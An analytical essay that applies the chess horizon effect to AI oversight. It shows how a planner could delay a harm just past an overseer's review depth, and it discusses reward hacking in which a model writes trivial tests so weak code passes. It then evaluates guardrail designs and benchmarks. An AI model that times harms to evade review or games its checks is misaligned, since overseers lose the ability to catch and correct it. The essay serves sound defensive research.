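Friedel was impressed until one of his readers, Timm Deeg, moved White's king and knight to different squares. These experiments showed that the checkmate had played no part in the computer's choice. Black was about to promote a pawn, and the sacrifice had only delayed this past the horizon. When the computer searched for a whole night, it went back to a losing king move. A single position with a known solution is therefore weak evidence that a program has overcome the effect. Deeg's method of changing the features that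 make the solution work is much more informative.

Modern programs find Kubbel's sacrifice within a second or two and then announce checkmate. Other studies have been harder for programs to solve. A reader ran Deep Rybka 3, a leading program at the time, for 36 hours on a study by J. Hasek in which White has to find a draw, and the program did not find it. In 2020 Friedel still considered the study a real challenge for computers. According to him, a program may not detect that it can never win the position, while a human player can see this. This is probably not the horizon effect in Berliner's sense, since nothing suggests that the program found a threat and delayed it. But it does show that a position can look stable in a very deep search even when the search has not determined the outcome.

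### What Stockfish does now

Stockfish still runs a quiescence search where its main search ends. A comment in the source code, reproduced in the walk-through *Quiescent Search* (2026), gives the purpose as "To fight this horizon effect". Much as in the pseudocode above, the program computes a stand pat score and then searches captures. If the side to move is in check, however, it skips the stand pat score and considers every way of getting out of check. This removes one error, since a player in check cannot leave things as they are.

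Most of the other additions make the search smaller. Stockfish skips captures that would lose too much in the exchange. It also skips most moves after the first two, except for checks, promotions and recaptures on the square where the opponent has just moved. If it rejects every capture, it returns the stand pat score.

An older version of Stockfish also searched some non-capturing checks at the start of the quiescence search, and it had an extension for checks in the main search. More recent code has neither. The extension may have been dropped because it added so little. Its value is estimated in the older code's comments at about one point on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. With a one-point advantage, a program would score about 50.1 per cent against its opponent.

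According to the same comments, late move reductions are worth about 98 points, equivalent to a score of about 64 per cent. With this technique, the program searches moves late in its ordering less deeply, and searches them again to full depth only if the result looks promising. Searching poor moves less deeply lets the program search better ones more deeply, so reductions have much the same effect as extensions. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, modern programs often use the conditions that once triggered extensions to exempt moves from reduction instead.

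Stockfish still uses singular extensions. It sets aside the best stored move, searches the alternatives to about half the depth, and extends the stored move by up to three plies if the alternatives score far enough below it. It may now also cut the stored move's depth, or stop searching the position, if the alternatives are good enough.

Chess programs still need fixes at the point where the main search gives way to the quiescence search. A search that considers only captures can't tell that a player has no legal move, so it may score a stalemate, which is a draw, as a large advantage for one side. Stockfish has a check for stalemate, which its developers simplified in April 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260415-1815* (2026). The check runs only in a narrow set of positions because running it everywhere would slow the search.

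Developers decide on such changes by playing the new version against the old one. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1856* (2025) records a change that limited the extensions Stockfish applies just before the quiescence search to positions with a deep enough stored result. In the longer of two tests, the new version won 27,784 games, lost 27,324 and drew 52,646, an advantage of about 1.5 Elo points, which would be too small to notice in a normal match. These results measure overall strength, not how often the program still makes errors because of the horizon effect.

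### The features of chess behind the remedies

All of these methods use the exact rules of chess. When a program searches six plies further, the position it reaches is exactly the one those moves would produce in the game, though its evaluation of that position may be wrong. The rules also give the program every legal move for each side, which the singular test needs to determine whether one move is much better than the alternatives.

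Simulation is also fast. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second, about 500 times the speed that Shannon considered very optimistic. Programs can therefore search the same line several times without changing the real board, first to find a good move, then to compare it with the alternatives, and then again at greater depth.

Chess also has a few kinds of forcing moves, such as captures and checks, that a program can recognise without understanding a plan. They are a small part of the legal moves but account for many of the sudden changes in the score. This is why a narrow search at the horizon corrects so many errors, and why the remaining errors tend to involve quiet moves.

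Finally, a chess game has a result that anyone can check. When a line ends in checkmate, the program can score it without estimating. Programmers can also use game results to test a remedy without agreeing on why it works. They can run a hundred thousand games with nothing at stake, count the wins, and drop any remedy that makes the program weaker, even if it seemed plausible.

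## From a program that misleads itself to a planner under review

In chess, the horizon effect arises within a single program. When a separate overseer reviews a planner's proposals, the overseer's limited search depth can lead it to approve a harmful plan. This limit can also change which plans the planner proposes, if those proposals depend on the overseer's scores.

### Scoring a plan to a fixed depth

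Suppose a plan p has effects at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let v_t(p) be the value of its effects at step t, with harms counted as negative. The plan's true value, V(p), is the sum over all steps. An overseer with review depth d computes something else:

S_d(p) = v_1(p) + v_2(p) + … + v_d(p) + e(s_d)

Here e(s_d) is a static evaluation of the state after step d. The analogue of the horizon effect needs two conditions:

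- The static evaluation misses a harm that comes after step d.
- Something selects the planner's proposals for a high S_d.

We assume e is zero to keep the arithmetic simple. The overseer then counts everything up to step d in full and nothing after it. This split is much like the two sets of rules that Berliner blamed for the horizon effect in chess programs.

Suppose a harmful plan brings a benefit of 6 at step 1 and a harm of 10 at step 2. The planner can postpone the harm, but each step of delay subtracts 0.5 from the plan's value. The planner also has a harmless plan that brings a benefit of 4 at step 1 and nothing later.

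With d = 3, the harmful plan scores −4 with no delay and −4.5 if the planner delays the harm by one step, to step 3. A second step of delay moves the harm to step 4, outside the review. The score is then 6 − 1 = 5, which beats the harmless plan, although the harmful plan's true value is −5. The table repeats the calculation for other depths, with just enough delay each time to move the harm past the review.

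| Review depth | Step at which the harm arrives | Score of the harmful plan | Score of the harmless plan | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (no delay needed) | 6 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 4 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | −5.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | −6 or 4 (a tie) |
| 6 | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

The harmful plan wins at every depth below 5, ties at 5 and loses from 6 onwards. Until the review is deep enough, each extra step of review makes the outcome slightly worse, because the planner gives up more to delay the harm, which still happens. The three-ply search likewise made its position worse by delaying the loss of the trapped bishop.

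### What postponement has to cost

More generally, let the harmful plan bring a benefit B, with its harm at step k if nothing delays it. Let the harmless plan be worth A, and let each step of delay cost c. Taking the harm past a review of depth d (where d is at least k − 1) needs d + 1 − k steps of delay, so the harmful plan wins if

d < k − 1 + (B − A)/c

In the example this gives 1 + 2/0.5 = 5. If each step of delay lowered the overseer's score by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the harmful plan would win at every depth below 41. If delay didn't lower the score at all, the harmful plan would win at every finite depth. Deeper review therefore works only where delay lowers the overseer's score.

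The formula does not include the size of the harm. A harm of 10,000 would need the same review depth as a harm of 10, because the overseer counts neither if it lies past the horizon. A review deep enough to catch small harms can therefore still miss large ones.

Delay in chess usually requires sacrifices, and a player eventually runs out of pawns to give away. On a computer, delay can take almost no extra effort, since scheduling a command to run next month is about as much work as running it now. Some plans are hard to delay, such as one that relies on a password about to expire, but an overseer can't generally count on this.

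The example assumes that the overseer approves the whole plan once. If it reviews the plan again after step 1, a review of depth 3 now reaches step 4 and finds the harm. The overseer can then stop the plan, and the planner gains nothing from the delay, unless step 1 has already made the harm unavoidable. Chess programs search again before every move, but the program still lost the bishop because by then it could no longer avoid the loss.

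Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove related results for a single planner that chooses its own steps. For any fixed lookahead of k steps, payoffs placed just beyond step k can make the planner fail. Keeping more partial plans does not fix step-by-step scoring, because for any number kept, there is some environment in which the planner drops the best one after the first step. This suggests that, for an overseer, comparing more candidates is a poor substitute for looking further along each of them.

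These worst-case proofs show that such environments exist, but not how common they are. In the same group's experiments, a language model answered questions by following links through a database of facts. The researchers built traps, first steps that scored well but led nowhere useful. Step-by-step scoring often chose these, and a short lookahead avoided many of them. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods did equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. Lookahead clearly helped, but the researchers had aimed the traps at step-by-step scoring and had not moved the bad outcomes to just beyond the lookahead.

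### Chance, selection and a planner that models its overseer

A harm can fall beyond the overseer's search depth by chance. An ordinary example is the Python upgrade that Chen and colleagues say they observed in practice, which later broke other services. The project's requirements did not call for a virtual environment (a separate Python installation for a single project). Creating one would have avoided the harm but taken a little more work.

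Nothing in this account suggests that the agent was trying to get past a reviewer. Chen and colleagues assume that the agents are not malicious, and attribute cases like this to limited reasoning. The harm comes late because a service may fail only when it next needs the old version, not because the planner arranged the delay. Strictly speaking, this is a failure to look far enough rather than a horizon effect in Berliner's sense, since no overseer had rejected a version of the plan with an earlier harm.

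Selection can produce the same outcome far more often, still without any intent. Suppose that one in a hundred of a planner's plans hides a late harm, and that each of these outscores every harmless plan. If the planner submits one plan at random, the chance of a hidden harm is 1 per cent. If it drafts ten plans independently and submits the one with the highest S_d, the chance rises to almost 10 per cent. With a hundred drafts it is about 63 per cent. The planner needs no information about what the overseer examines, because choosing the highest score is enough to favour the harmful plans.

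Reinforcement learning on an overseer's scores and picking the best of many drafts both select in this way. Retrying until a guardrail approves does so more weakly. The guardrail's feedback may lead the agent to a safer action or to one whose harm the guardrail fails to forecast.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives experimental evidence of selection over more than one step. It defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. In one of its settings, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The overseer checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would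 pass. The model earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests.

In that experiment, the first step passes an honest check and the second does the damage. The harm isn't postponed, so the experiment only partly matches the delay example. But it does show that training can lead a system to exploit a gap between what an overseer scores and what the overseer wants, without any instruction to look for one.

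### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the wider pattern "nearest unblocked strategy", which is also the title of a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. According to the page, when people add a penalty to rule out the plan that an AI system rates best, the next-best plan may be the most similar one that avoids the penalty.

In the page's example, an AI system that maximises human happiness plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, and the system turns to cocaine. They penalise the drugs listed in law, and it considers inventing an unlisted one. After several more patches, the system finds that it could alter people's brains to produce large amounts of their own opiates. The page also notes that people do something similar when a law bans a profitable practice and they replace it with a close variant that barely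 complies.

A review depth works like one of these penalties. It blocks plans whose harm arrives by step d, and the nearest unblocked plan is the same plan with its harm delayed to step d + 1. Raising d is only a patch, because the harm can move past the new depth too.

According to Arbital, the problem keeps coming back when a process searches for whatever meets its criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the near neighbours of a bad plan, and people can't specify exactly what they value. Timing alone is a simpler case, because a plan's neighbours are just later versions of it. If each scores lower than the last, patching eventually works. But the planner can change more than the timing. If delay lowers the score too much, the next plan might cause a harm well inside the review period, of a kind that the score doesn't count.

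A commenter on the page objects that sensible developers would not build a system that maximises a crude score and relies on patches, because the design looks doomed. That is a reasonable reply to the happiness example, but it is less reassuring about review depth. Guardrails that check only a limited distance ahead already exist, and so do agents that retry until a guardrail approves.

### When the planner knows the limit

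A planner that models its overseer could do in one attempt what selection does over many. It would need an estimate of the review depth to choose the delay. In the example with d = 3, such a planner would delay the harm by two steps, because a third would lose another 0.5 and gain nothing. If the overseer later looked further ahead, the planner could adjust without more training, as long as it knew about the change.

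Training itself might push a system towards this. In *Mechanism 1*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns that penalising a system for tampering that people discover late may teach it to avoid only the tampering they would eventually catch.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the late harms. If they arise by chance, each extra step of review catches some of them, and the rest don't move later. If selection produces them, a deeper review may work very well at first but lose much of its effect as training continues. Against a planner that knows the new depth, it might not work well even at first.

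### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

An overseer has no exact rules like those of chess, so it has to predict a plan's effects, and its predictions get worse the further ahead it looks. Chen and colleagues add that a change in the environment or interference by an attacker can create a risk at any stage, so a forecast of limited length cannot reliably cover it.

Poor forecasts can create a horizon even where the overseer sets no limit. Suppose the overseer looks at every future step but discounts each harm by its confidence in the forecast, which is 0.9 at one step, 0.81 at two, and so on. If delay doesn't reduce a plan's value, the harmful plan scores higher than the harmless one once its harm is sixteen steps away, because the overseer then counts a harm of 10 as about 1.9. If each step of delay lowers the plan's value by 0.5, the harmful plan never scores higher, however long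 the delay. The loss from delay matters for the same reason as before, although there is no longer a fixed depth to get past.

Some harms don't appear in the score at any depth. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent cleans up log files, which leaves later audits with nothing to trace. An overseer that scores only whether the task is done and the machine still works could look a year ahead and find nothing wrong. Shannon's count of pieces also leaves out a lot, but a neglected weakness in chess eventually leads to a lost piece or a checkmate, which the program does count. Farquhar and colleagues point out that winning is clearly defined in chess, whereas tasks such as conversation or using a computer are so complex that it is hard to write down a reward that matches what people want.

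Unlike plans in the world, chess also has a final position that settles the result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or interactions it takes to complete. In the Python case, even a review of the entire task would miss the harm, because the task ends with a working project and the harm comes later.

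Setting a much later end date only postpones this problem. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a proposal for penalising an AI agent's side effects, scores plans over a fixed period far longer than the agent is supposed to plan for. It still has to deal with what it calls "impact shunting", in which the agent delays an effect until the period is over and the effect no longer counts.

The last difference is that an overseer may know more than the planner, whereas a chess program checking its own move has only the information it used to find the move. An administrator who knows that other services use the system's Python can reject the upgrade immediately, without a forecast. In effect, the administrator has a better static evaluation than the planner.

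The overseer may also know less and be unable to tell. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if an observer fails to perceive a difference between two things shown separately, it cannot discover that difference from its own observations of them. An overseer is in that position when two plans look identical up to step d and differ only afterwards. If asked whether its review was deep enough, it would give the same answer for both. It could learn of the gap from another observer that can tell the plans apart.

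A much more capable planner makes this even harder. Farquhar and colleagues recall a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning, so the game's outcome could settle the matter. When an overseer cannot follow a plan in the real world, the plan may be excellent, or it may lead to a situation that the overseer scores wrongly. Rejecting every such plan would be safer but would also lose the good ones.

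### What researchers have and have not observed

There is evidence of harms that occur after a check would have ended, and of training that produces strategies an overseer does not detect. But nobody seems to have documented an AI agent in ordinary use postponing a harm so that it fell just after the period its overseer reviewed.

The evidence for the weaker claims is also limited. The Python case is a single report, and Chen and colleagues' claim that a guardrail would probably approve it is a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues built their three settings so that a multi-step hack was available. Two lasted only two steps, and the third was a small grid world in which the agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. The results show that ordinary training can find such a hack when one is available, but they give little evidence of how often one is available elsewhere.

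*Agent MechSuits* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often harm follows harmless preparation. It tests ways of steering command-line agents built on models whose internals researchers can inspect. Part of the evaluation required runs in which an agent took several harmless or preparatory steps and then issued a clearly harmful command, but such runs were rare. Weaker models, such as Gemma2-9B, tended to attempt the whole harmful task in the first step and spend the later steps fixing that attempt.

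This is some evidence that current agents of this type seldom spread a harmful plan over time. It is weak evidence about more capable agents, because *Agent MechSuits* attributes the pattern largely to poor planning, and more capable agents may plan better. A run also counts only if a later command is clearly harmful, so a run like the Python upgrade, in which every command looks reasonable and the damage appears elsewhere, would probably not be counted.

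A more direct test would be to train similar planners under overseers with different review depths and record when the harms occur. If late harms were due to chance, their timing would not depend on the depth. If selection caused them and delay were penalized, they would cluster just past each overseer's limit, and if the depth changed, they would move only with further training. A planner that modelled its overseer would move them as soon as it learned of the change. If delay were not penalized, the clustering might disappear, since the planner would have no reason to prefer the first step past the review to a later one, so the experimenters would also need to control the penalty for delay.

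## The case for looking further where a plan is unsettled

An overseer with a fixed review depth spends as much effort on a step that renames a file as on one that deletes an archive, and it stops after step d even if the deletion is step d + 1. Chess programmers dealt with a similar problem by continuing the search wherever a large change was pending. On the view set out here, an overseer should do the same, keeping its review short while little is happening and extending it when a large change is coming.

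The best argument for this view is that it can stop a planner from gaining by delay. A planner can delay a harm past any fixed review depth if delay doesn't lower its score, and on a computer delay often takes almost no effort. But such a delay usually leaves something behind, such as a command that sits in the computer's scheduler until it runs next month. Suppose the overseer must continue its review until any such command has run. In the earlier example with a review depth of 3, the planner gained by moving a harm from step 2 to step 4. Under this rule the end of the review moves with the harm, so the planner loses 0.5 for each step of delay and gains nothing.

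### When a plan has settled

By analogy with a quiet chess position, a plan's state is quiet when three things are true:

- No irreversible step is pending, either later in the plan or in a scheduler.
- No grant of access or money is open, so nobody can still use a password, permission or budget that the plan handed out.
- No process that the plan started is still running.

The test has to count only what the plan itself opened, because a company's computers run hundreds of other processes and would never pass.

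The overseer can use a rough equivalent of a chess program's stand pat score by asking whether things would stay as they are if the agent stopped at this point and nobody intervened. They would not if a deletion were due on Friday, or if a temporary account could still make payments.

A review based on this test might run as follows:

```
review(plan, d):
    examine the first d steps and their consequences
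    open = pending irreversible steps, open grants, running processes
    while open is not empty:
        if the review budget has run out: return "unsettled"
        follow one item in open until it closes
        add anything new that it opens
    return the score of the final state
```

The continued review, like a search of captures, is narrow because it follows only a few possibilities. Suppose each step could turn out in ten ways. Following every possibility for three more steps would take 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 forecasts, while following three open items for three steps each, along the most likely course, would take nine.

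In chess, captures run out within thirty plies, but a plan's open items may never close. For example, a plan to set up a web server succeeds only if the server keeps running. The overseer therefore needs a search budget, and it should not approve a plan by default if the plan is still unsettled when the budget runs out. It could pass the plan to a person, or require an expiry date on each grant of access so that access ends without further action.

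### Steps that call for a longer look

The quiet test applies where the ordinary review ends. Within the review, an overseer can also look further along the plan when a step has a specified kind of consequence. This consequence-triggered extension resembles the extra ply that chess programs added for a check. Triggers might include deleting data, spending money, sending information outside the organisation and changing something that other programs depend on.

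The Python upgrade described earlier shows why an overseer might want both rules. After the upgrade no irreversible step is pending, no grant is open and no new process is running, so the state passes the quiet test even though other services are about to fail. A trigger for hard-to-reverse changes would make the overseer consider what else on the machine uses Python, but only if the overseer recognised the upgrade as hard to reverse.

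Singular extensions deepen a chess search where its conclusion depends on one move. An overseer can use a similar idea to find the important steps in a plan without a list of them. To test whether the whole plan depends on a step, the overseer supposes that the step fails and nobody notices. If a later step would expose the failure or make up for it, an ordinary review is enough. Otherwise the overseer examines the step more closely, perhaps by having the agent try it on a copy first. This test can pick out important steps that look harmless, such as making a backup.

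An overseer could apply Berliner's proposal to remember bad effects by keeping a register of harms. Whenever it rejects a draft, it records the harm, the cause and what would prevent it. It then checks each revision against every entry, even if the harm would now occur beyond the review depth. This addresses the problem of an agent that retries until it gets approval, because the plan most similar to a rejected one may be the same plan with the harm delayed.

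The register has a gap because it contains only harms from drafts the overseer has seen. If the planner writes a hundred drafts privately and submits the one it expects to score best, the overseer may never see the version with an early harm, and the register stays empty.

### A database migration

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent proposes six steps.

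| Step | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | Nothing |
| 2. Give a migration account write access to both databases | A grant of access |
| 3. Copy the records to the new database | Nothing |
| 4. Start a process that copies new orders from the old database to the new one | A running process |
| 5. Switch the company's website to the new database | Nothing |
| 6. Delete the old database | Nothing, but the step is irreversible |

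An overseer that always looks five steps ahead stops reviewing after the switch. At that point the website works and both databases hold the same number of records, so the overseer approves the plan.

Under the quiet test, the overseer cannot stop there, because the deletion is pending, the account still has access and the copying process is still running. It follows each of these a little further. The company's monthly billing program still reads the old database, so the next billing run, three weeks away, will fail. No step withdraws the account's access, so the account will be able to change customer records indefinitely. The copying process will keep trying to read a database that no longer exists.

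The overseer rejects the plan and records the billing failure in its register. The agent then submits a revision in which a script deletes the old database after thirty days. This looks more cautious, and an overseer that looked ahead three weeks would see billing run successfully. But the billing program will still be reading the old database when the script deletes it, so the register entry still applies and the overseer rejects the revision too.

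Whether this works depends on how the overseer words the entry. "Do not delete the old database at step 6" would let the thirty-day script through, but "Do not delete databases" would stop any migration from finishing. The useful version links the deletion to the program that depends on the data, which is the level of generality Berliner wanted from descriptions of threats on the board.

A corrupt backup hardly matters while the old database exists, because the company can make another. After the deletion in step 6, the backup is the only record that could reveal or repair a mistake in the copying. The deletion therefore makes the backup in step 1 critical, but an overseer that judged the steps one at a time, in order, would have no reason to pause at step 1. An overseer that sees the whole plan can require the agent to restore the backup on a spare machine and compare the records before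 deleting anything.

In a third draft, the agent moves the billing program to the new database and runs a trial bill. It also tests the backup, stops the copying process, withdraws the account's access and only then deletes the old database. The final state passes the quiet test.

A quiet test can identify where to look further, but the overseer still has to find out that the billing program uses the old database. In chess, every possible capture can be worked out from the rules, but the overseer would need something like a log of the programs that connect to the database, and a month's log would miss a program that connects once a year.

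### Forecasts at every step

Each of the existing systems discussed below applies some of these rules, but none applies all of them. SafePred, the predictive guardrail that Chen and colleagues presented in February 2026, makes a short-term and a long-term forecast before every action. The instructions for the long-term forecast cover several of the triggers above by having the model consider whether an action could delete data, commit the agent to a path that is hard to undo, or block a later step. A worrying forecast can lead the guardrail to reject the action, but it does not make the guardrail look further ahead, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid the drift that builds up in step-by-step forecasts.

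SafePred also has a partial register of harms. After a rejection, the agent uses the accompanying guidance to rewrite its plan. Later forecasts take the new plan as input, so a harm found once can influence later reviews. But the agent writes the plan, so the warning is lost if the agent removes it.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks with an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. OS-Harm contains computer tasks in which the agent may misbehave or encounter hidden malicious instructions. WASP tests whether the agent resists such instructions on websites. The table compares results for SafePred, HarmonyGuard (a reactive guardrail), and the agent with no guardrail.

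| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These results are good overall, but most of them provide little evidence about late harms. Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk. In OS-Harm they identified 44 tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text or writing code that only appears to pass its tests. The agent already followed policy on 41 of these without a guardrail, and on all 44 with SafePred. It also followed policy on all 44 when its prompt included a general safety instruction, but it then completed only one task.

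The reported completion rate for SafePred on the 44 long-term tasks is 35.0 per cent, which is identical to the overall figure and cannot be right, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. Subtracting the short-term results from the totals gives 11 completed tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail. SafePred's advantage on long-term risks is therefore three more tasks within policy and one more completed. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, compliance fell back to about its level without a guardrail. This would be expected if the forecast helped, but a difference of three tasks is too small to establish that it did.

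A language model judged whether the agent had followed policy, and nobody waited to see whether harm occurred later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks hardly represent delayed or cumulative harms. The forecasts also nearly doubled the tokens used per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tasks took three times as long.

SafePred's assumption that the agent isn't malicious matters for the guardrail's forecasts as well as for the choice of tests, because the guardrail reads the agent's own reasoning and plan as part of its input. A planner that wanted approval could describe an unsettled state as settled, and the guardrail might use that description in its forecast.

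*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a faster design that keeps a running estimate of risk instead of writing out forecasts. The design uses a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-size summary after each step, so the overseer doesn't have to reread the whole run. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

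Before each action, DreamGuard predicts what the summary will be afterwards and calculates two scores. One estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the other, called prefix risk, estimates whether the run so far is leading towards a hazard. In training, the target for prefix risk is 1 at a hazardous step and shrinks with distance before it. With a decay constant of 2, for instance, the targets for the three preceding steps, counting backwards, would be 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

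DreamGuard blocks an action if its hazard score is high enough. If a combination of the hazard score and recent prefix risk passes a separate threshold, DreamGuard holds the action, which stops the run for a cautious response. Lin and colleagues set these thresholds by recording the highest score in each run known to be safe, then choosing values that only a small share of those runs would exceed.

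Prefix risk is a little like a learned quiet test, since it rises as a run heads towards a large harmful change. But DreamGuard does not search further when the score is high. It predicts one step ahead and relies on what it learned in training about how such runs tend to end.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs and 3.7 per cent of safe ones. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. But Lin and colleagues had trained and calibrated DreamGuard on other runs from the same benchmark. The test may also have been small, since every detection rate they report for SafetyDrift is a multiple of 1/27.

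With the same thresholds, DreamGuard flagged 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs on three other benchmarks, and 10 to 29 per cent of safe ones. On one of them, ASSE-Security, it intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8 per cent of unsafe runs. These benchmarks mainly contain immediate hazards, which give less warning, so the drop doesn't show that the method fails on slow harms elsewhere. But the evidence that it detects slow harms early comes almost entirely from the benchmark it was trained on.

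Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the recurrent summary of earlier steps, DreamGuard flagged every unsafe run in ASSE-Security but also 73.7 per cent of the safe ones. The summary seems to help mainly by showing which suspicious-looking actions are harmless.

On SafetyDrift, SafePred flagged 37.0 per cent of unsafe runs and 44.4 per cent of safe ones, which is worse than guessing. It took 7.7 seconds per call, compared with 0.03 for DreamGuard. Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through its screen, so the change of setting may explain part of this poor result.

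### Review before irreversible actions

An overseer that reviews only selected steps can put more effort into each. Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office for an online shop. An AI agent handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A second model, the supervisor, watched the run and could intervene only just before an irreversible action (a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or declaring the task complete). It could replace one such action per run and was not told whether the run would fail.

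Because the simulation can return to any earlier state, Canale and Soulis could measure what each intervention achieved. They restored the state before the action, substituted the supervisor's choice and ran the agent from there five times. They did the same with the agent's original action, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The score is the difference between the two success rates, minus five points for each intervention.

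Five supervisors monitored 87 runs, 62 failed and 25 successful. The best two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 29.1 and 27.5 points, a gap too small to rank them. The lowest, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 18.1. Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failed runs, and each raised false alarms in between one and eight of the 25 successful runs.

The failing runs all came from three weaker agents, so a supervisor might have guessed the outcome from an agent's style. Canale and Soulis checked this by adding more successful runs by the weaker agents. The supervisors intervened in only 8 per cent of cases where a weaker agent was succeeding, so they do not seem to have relied on style.

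These results support concentrating review on irreversible actions. A run had about 17 of them on average, and the failing runs averaged 66 steps. When GPT-6.1 Sol examined the failed runs afterwards and could choose any step to correct, 90 per cent of its valid answers named a step just before an irreversible action. For this model at least, reviewing only those steps would have excluded few of the corrections it chose.

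Choosing the right moment was harder than recognising that something was wrong. On the same failed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards but by only 30.6 when it supervised them live. Its live interventions tended to come early and make the agent read a document or an order. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake, so a supervisor that can intervene only once can waste that intervention by responding to the first trigger.

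The experiment is a limited test of reviewing unsettled plans. The agents made honest mistakes and did not try to get past the supervisor. The designers had listed the irreversible actions in advance, so no supervisor had to recognise one. A run's success depended on the final state of the simulation, which leaves out harms that appear after the task is over. The supervisors' success shows that attention at these points is useful, but not how far ahead an overseer should look from them.

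### Choices that an overseer has to recognise

Many important steps are not marked as important. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied decisions that an agent makes without telling the user, such as changing how it measures success. They built a system that organises the agent's code and actions into a graph linked to the original evidence, and added it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

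Before carrying out a plan, the agent checks whether the plan leaves open a choice that could change the result, and if so it has to ask the user. It reviews any tool failure or material change to its approach before reporting its work. After carrying out a plan, or after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, it also checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Only the first check can prevent a step, since the others cover work the agent has already done.

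One case shows why a tool failure is a sensible trigger for a review. An agent was comparing a new optimisation method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. Its usual way of running the problems in parallel failed, so it ran them one after another. The replacement code used a single stream of random numbers for all of them, whereas the baseline had used a separate stream for each. Without the reviews, the agent reported that it had used the same settings, but with them it found the difference, corrected it and reran the comparison.

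Sun and colleagues describe five such cases, and in each the agent told the user about the problem only when the reviews were switched on. But the researchers ran each version once and chose cases based on known problems, so the results show that the triggers can work, but not how often.

The larger tests suggest that recognising an important choice is hard. In one, eight models read records of real coding sessions up to the point where a user objected to something the agent had done. Each model had to identify the decision at issue, and two other models graded the answers from 0 to 1. Even with the evidence graph, the highest average score was 0.518.

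False alarms were also common. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. With the evidence graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 per cent of the sessions with such a decision and 84 per cent of those without. GLM-5.3 flagged 54 per cent of the sessions with one and 16 per cent of those without. If only one session in ten contained a decision worth raising, nearly three-quarters of GLM-5.3's alerts would be false alarms, and it would miss almost half of the decisions worth raising.

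Looking further from each starting point did not reliably improve the results. Sun and colleagues let the system follow links between pieces of code for one, two or three steps, and the best distance varied with the measure. The finding applies only indirectly to plans, because these links are not future steps of a plan. It suggests that choosing where to start may matter more than going further from there.

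### Harms that leave nothing pending

Fixed triggers can miss harm, just as the capture search missed the pawn push that trapped Berliner's bishop. An agent can write insecure code and leave no irreversible step pending, no grant open and no process running. The harm comes when somebody exploits the code, perhaps a year later.

Selection makes this worse, because it favours plans that the triggers miss. In the earlier example, a planner that submitted the best of a hundred drafts had about a 63 per cent chance of submitting a harmful one. If a quiet test removes nine in ten of the harmful drafts, that chance falls to almost 10 per cent, but it returns to about 63 per cent if the planner writes a thousand drafts. Training on the overseer's decisions could have a similar effect, because the planner could learn to produce harms that leave nothing pending.

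Defenders of the approach can reasonably reply that an overseer that still examines every plan to depth d, and uses triggers only to look further, finds everything that a fixed review to depth d would find, and sometimes more. This holds only if the extra review doesn't take time away from the review to depth d. Berliner's CAPS-II saved effort by searching very selectively and missed things that a shallow search of every move would have found. An overseer that skipped ordinary steps to make time for longer reviews elsewhere could make the same mistake.

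### Letting a critic choose the line

Another way to decide where to look further is to let an opponent of the plan choose. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to judge questions too complex for them to examine directly. Two systems argue for opposing answers in short statements, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. In a debate about a plan, one system defends it and the other looks for the chain of consequences most likely to show that it is harmful.

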